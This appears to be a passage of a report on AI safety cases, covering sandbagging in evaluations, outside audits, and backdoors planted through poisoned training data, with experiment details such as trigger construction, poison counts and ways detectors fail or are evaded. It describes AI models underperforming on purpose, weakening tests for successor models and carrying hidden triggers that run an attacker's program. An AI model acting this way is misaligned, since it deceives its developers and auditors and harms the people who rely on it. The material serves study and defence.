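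### How much confidence a safety case can give

A decision-maker has to combine doubts about sandbagging with other doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how quickly these add up, using a small part of a case about cyberattacks in which seven components must all hold. For 95% confidence in all seven, assessors need about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in all seven is only 48%.

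A full case has many more components. If it had seventy, each would need about 99.93% confidence. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that figure for a claim such as "the model did its best on the test".

The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A case with two different arguments for the same claim could survive the failure of one. DeepMind's case has some of this protection, because its claim is supposed to hold if the model lacks either ability. But sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests at once.

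The study also tries using AI models as the experts who estimate these probabilities. Several models give estimates and revise them in rounds, as human experts do in the Delphi method. This process is easier to repeat and inspect than a private human judgement, but that does not guarantee accurate estimates. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If one of them belongs to the same family as the system under assessment, part of the evidence about that system comes from a closely related model.

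### When AI produces the evidence

AI models also write test software, run experiments and summarise results. Barrett and colleagues warn that this could become circular at Google, where Gemini models help to write and review code. A model that worked on the testing software could weaken a test that its successor would later have to pass. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising. It could happen even without a scheming model, because engineers who rely on AI might gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice a bad test.

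Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research first among its pathways to catastrophic harm. Such sandbagging is spread over many pieces of work, so each weak result could look like an ordinary disappointment and there might be no single failure to investigate.

A developer could look for this by giving a model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Suppose the model completed 10% of the tasks described as safety research and 16% of the others. If the two sets were equally hard and large enough to rule out chance, the description would be the likely cause of the gap.

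An open refusal would damage an assurance case less than poor work that looks like an honest attempt, because a refusal leaves an obvious gap that an engineer can fill. The poor work may go into the file as a finding that a method doesn't work or that a test found no problem. If a model completes ten items where it could have completed sixteen, more than a third of the achievable work is missing, and the finished report may not show it.

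Like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, such a comparison keeps the task the same and changes the setting. It takes few enough resources to use routinely, but it finds only underperformance that depends on the description. A model that held back equally on both versions would show no gap.

The aircraft software rules offer a sensible starting point, which is to qualify the tool or check its output. Nobody yet knows how to qualify a general AI model against deliberate underperformance, so the developer has to check the output. People could repeat a random sample of the experiments, and a model from another company could attempt the rest. Any disagreement with the original results would be worth investigating, but agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence because they may share faults.

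### What an outside auditor would need

DeepMind's reviewers worked mainly from published documents. They could identify gaps in the argument but couldn't tell whether the company had private evidence to fill them. They want future reviewers to be able to run tests themselves, change the prompts, read records of individual runs and watch the monitors operate. They also want developers to say which measures they took against sandbagging. If something must stay confidential, the developer should at least state that it exists and let trusted reviewers see it.

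*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) goes further. It proposes giving auditors access to models' internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the assurance sought. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, which would bring AI-produced evidence into the audit.

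The proposal defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. The second, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, uses more private information and relies less on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

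Even the fourth level, described this way, concerns deception by the company. A sandbagging model would deceive its developer too, and an honest developer would unknowingly pass the false result to the auditor. Auditors therefore need enough access to design their own tests, not just to confirm that the company ran the tests it reported. For example, American regulators had the Volkswagens but missed the defeat device as long as they followed the standard procedure.

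Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or incidents. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months of work over three months. Reviews that long would have trouble keeping up with frequent releases unless they began before the model was finished.

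A company that pays for its own audit can also choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient. The proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay for audits. It also recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Their case for access is still convincing, because DeepMind's reviewers ran into the same limits on access.

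Few developers had committed to much checking of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, the highest was 34%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

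Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit suits a company's governance and security practices, which change slowly, but it could miss several generations of models, so each important release would need its own tests.

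## Poisoned training data and the supply chain of AI models

Sandbagging could arise in a model without anyone planning it. Outsiders can also plant hidden behaviour, for instance by publishing web pages that an AI developer later collects as training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could give a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. An attacker needs no access to the developer's code, build pipeline or signing keys.

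### What goes into a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they adjust it with smaller, chosen data sets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many companies skip pretraining and fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own examples.

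A finished model can depend on data from thousands of websites and on several earlier models. Its developers may have trained it to imitate a larger model, or made it by averaging the weights of two others. The product that customers use also includes prompts, filters, search tools and the software that runs the model.

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for collecting data and for training and running models. These depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, and the whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code. No company necessarily uses this exact set, and the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

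Malicious code is still the more familiar part of the problem. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. A scanner or a safer file format can stop this kind of attack. Poisoned weights are numbers that make the model behave badly in certain circumstances, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to find.

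### Why tests miss a trigger

A model with a back door behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers. A million test prompts with 100 three-word sequences in each would cover less than a millionth of them.

A clean model and a poisoned one would almost certainly get the same results on those prompts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with ordinary tests of Thompson's compiler. Unlike a sandbagging model, a poisoned one doesn't have to recognise that it is being tested, because the testers never type the phrase.

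### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that could mean well over 100,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number would do instead:

1. They took up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, added the word "SUDO" in angle brackets as the trigger, and followed it with 400 to 900 random tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The model was meant to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.
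2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data.
3. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.
4. They gave the models 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what the models wrote next. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is.

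Gibberish is fairly harmless, and Anthropic explains that it is easy to measure and shows up right after pretraining, whereas a back door that inserts flaws into code can be measured reliably only after further training.

Text is noticeably damaged when perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

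"Near-constant" is a fair description, though results across model sizes matched more closely with 500 documents than with 250. In Anthropic's curves for 250 documents, the smallest model learned the trigger last and finished at an increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest, so larger size gave no protection.

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. One poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so its scores would not have revealed the back door.

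#### What it leaves open

The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

The experiment also did not include realistic post-training. In a simulation with the models that switched to German, a little extra training cut the success rate to almost zero in one model and below 30% in another. But this training used German questions with English answers, which contradict the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't count on having such examples.

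The attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The obstacle may not be large, however. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale data set at $60.

### Later results

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a different attack, in which poisoned examples make a model reveal its private training data, and also found that the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples changed little as the data set grew. With 100 poisoned examples, attackers could extract roughly 6% to 7.5% of the data almost word for word as the data set grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000.

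In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful back door can survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out computer commands. The back door was supposed to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

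They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. This table gives the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size | Rare punctuation | Ordinary file path |
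|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

On ordinary prompts, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they scored roughly the same as clean agents on capability tests. The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective. With the largest model and the file path, their success rate was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the documents that stated the rule. This makes poisoned training data harder to filter, because a plausible technical note is harder to spot than a staged conversation.

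These results also limit what anyone can conclude from the 2025 experiment's figure of 250 documents. The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, ten times the 250, the punctuation trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not report results for so few documents with the file path, the stronger trigger. Nobody has yet shown how many documents an attacker would need to plant a behaviour like this in a leading model.

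### What detection methods achieve

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are public. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies partly on poisoned models' tendency to memorise and leak the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. It also looks for unusual patterns inside the model and in its output.

Leaks are less useful if the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose back door responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the back door.

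*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model to compare against. Three methods that search automatically for suspicious prompts never found a planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

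Trying candidate words one by one did better, and identified the trigger wherever the back door worked well. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, so the test shows only that a defender would recognise the trigger after thinking to try it. Most of the models had also been trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than an attacker could expect to achieve on the web. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every back door.

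*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for a back door's trigger without running the model. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary back doors tested, all in two small models. But an attacker who knows the method can train the model to push the trigger down the ranking. A clean scan, like valid provenance, is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no back door if the attacker has prepared for it.

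### Why ordinary software controls fall short

Cesarano and Monperrus give four reasons why the controls that protect ordinary software do not carry over to AI.

Training does not repeat exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and the processors in a training cluster don't always finish in the same order. Over millions of steps the differences grow, and two runs produce different weights. Rebuilding the software on clean machines could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but retraining a model on clean machines would produce a different hash whether or not anyone had tampered with the original. Even an exact repetition would not expose poisoned data, because training on the same data would plant the same back door.

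An intruder in a training cluster could therefore produce poisoned weights that carry a valid attestation, as the malicious TanStack packages did. Nobody could detect the poisoning by comparing hashes.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating training from the steps that can give identical results each time: preparing the data, converting file formats and compressing the weights. Outsiders could repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on trust in the cluster, perhaps supported by hardware that signs a record of what it ran. Another idea is to repeat the training and check whether the result is statistically similar. That could catch crude tampering, but two models might match on every test and differ only on an unknown trigger.

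The second reason is that components affect one another's behaviour without any file recording the connection. A set of fine-tuned adjustments works properly only with the exact base model it was trained for. A safety filter that suits one model may let through harmful answers from another. If a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may replace it without notice, and the company's test reports then describe a combination that no longer exists. A file that locks the version of every part would remedy this, but a customer can't enforce it on a provider that keeps the weights.

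AI systems also tend to fail without obvious errors. A program with an incompatible library often crashes, but a model with an unsuitable filter keeps giving plausible answers. To trace a decline in quality, operators would have to record which version of each component produced each answer.

A model can have several parents. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a data set used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models based on it where feasible, but nobody had a complete list of them. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent models with several parents. Ordinary programs also combine many components, so the number of parents seems less of a problem than the lack of traces. When two models are averaged, an inspector can't find either of them as a separate file in the result.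 Companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their data.

### Attesting how a model was made

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that every model, data set or package must pass before an organisation trains with it or puts it into service. The supplier provides two sets of claims:

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
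| Data sets and their versions | Name, version and hash of the file |
| Training code and configuration | A file format that cannot run code when loaded |
| Software environment | Whether the release includes custom code |
| Training settings | Results of security scans |
| Processors and drivers | Summary of basic tests |
| Times, logs and hashes of the results | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

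The supplier signs the training claims and ties them to the hash of the weights, so nobody can attach them to a different file. Some details, such as the training settings, appear only as hashes. An auditor who later receives the settings can confirm they are the originals, but a customer learns nothing from the hash alone.

The checkpoint inspects the file format, verifies any signatures, scans the files and can use results from a trial run in a sealed environment. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artefact and records why. For example, it would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run code until the supplier signed or repackaged it. The scanners also need protection, since the proposal's list of tools includes Trivy.

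Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle back doors may escape these checks and that the design does not fully protect against attackers who adapt. They have not published results yet. Their planned measure of coverage counts the steps of an attack at which at least one rule raises an alarm. This could overstate how well the checkpoint works, because an alarm about a missing signature would count as a success against a poisoned model, even though a harmless unsigned model would set off the same alarm.

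Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face which found that provenance details were often incomplete and rarely signed. Signing weights is worthwhile because it stops anyone without the key from passing off altered weights as the developer's. But it would not have kept out the 250 documents, because they affect the weights before anyone signs them.

### A signed training record in a safety case

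Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a downloaded model to advise nurses on infusion pump settings. The supplier's training system signs a record that base model B, data set D and training code C produced weights with hash W. The hospital claims in its safety case that the fine-tuned model will not cause an overdose.

The record supports these claims:

- The hospital runs the weights that the supplier trained, provided that the installed file has the hash W. A compressed version would need its own record.
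- The supplier used B, D and C. This depends on the training system and the signing key being sound.
- The safety tests concern the right model, provided that the test report also gives W.
- If somebody later discovers poison in B or D, the hospital can find out that its adviser may be affected.

It leaves these claims untouched:

- D contains no poisoned examples.
- B has no back door. B needs a record of its own, and so does any model from which it descends.
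- Nothing else influenced the training. An intruder could have added data and still received a signed record.
- The advice is medically sound in ordinary use.
- No trigger makes the adviser recommend a dangerous dose.

Access to the training data makes the first of these unsupported claims easier to investigate, but not easy to establish. The 2025 experiment trained its 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Once someone discovers the trigger phrase, a computer can search the stored data for it, so the record, like an SBOM, is more useful after an incident than before.

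The hospital can better support the last claim by making the overdose impossible whatever the adviser recommends. The pump can enforce a maximum dose in separate software, and a nurse can confirm each change. Hu and colleagues recommend similar limits for computer agents, such as minimal permissions and checks on commands before they run. Testers can test the pump's limits by sending it dangerous settings directly, without knowing the trigger. The limits would not catch a wrong dose within the permitted range, so the hospital would still depend partly on the model and the nurse who checks it.
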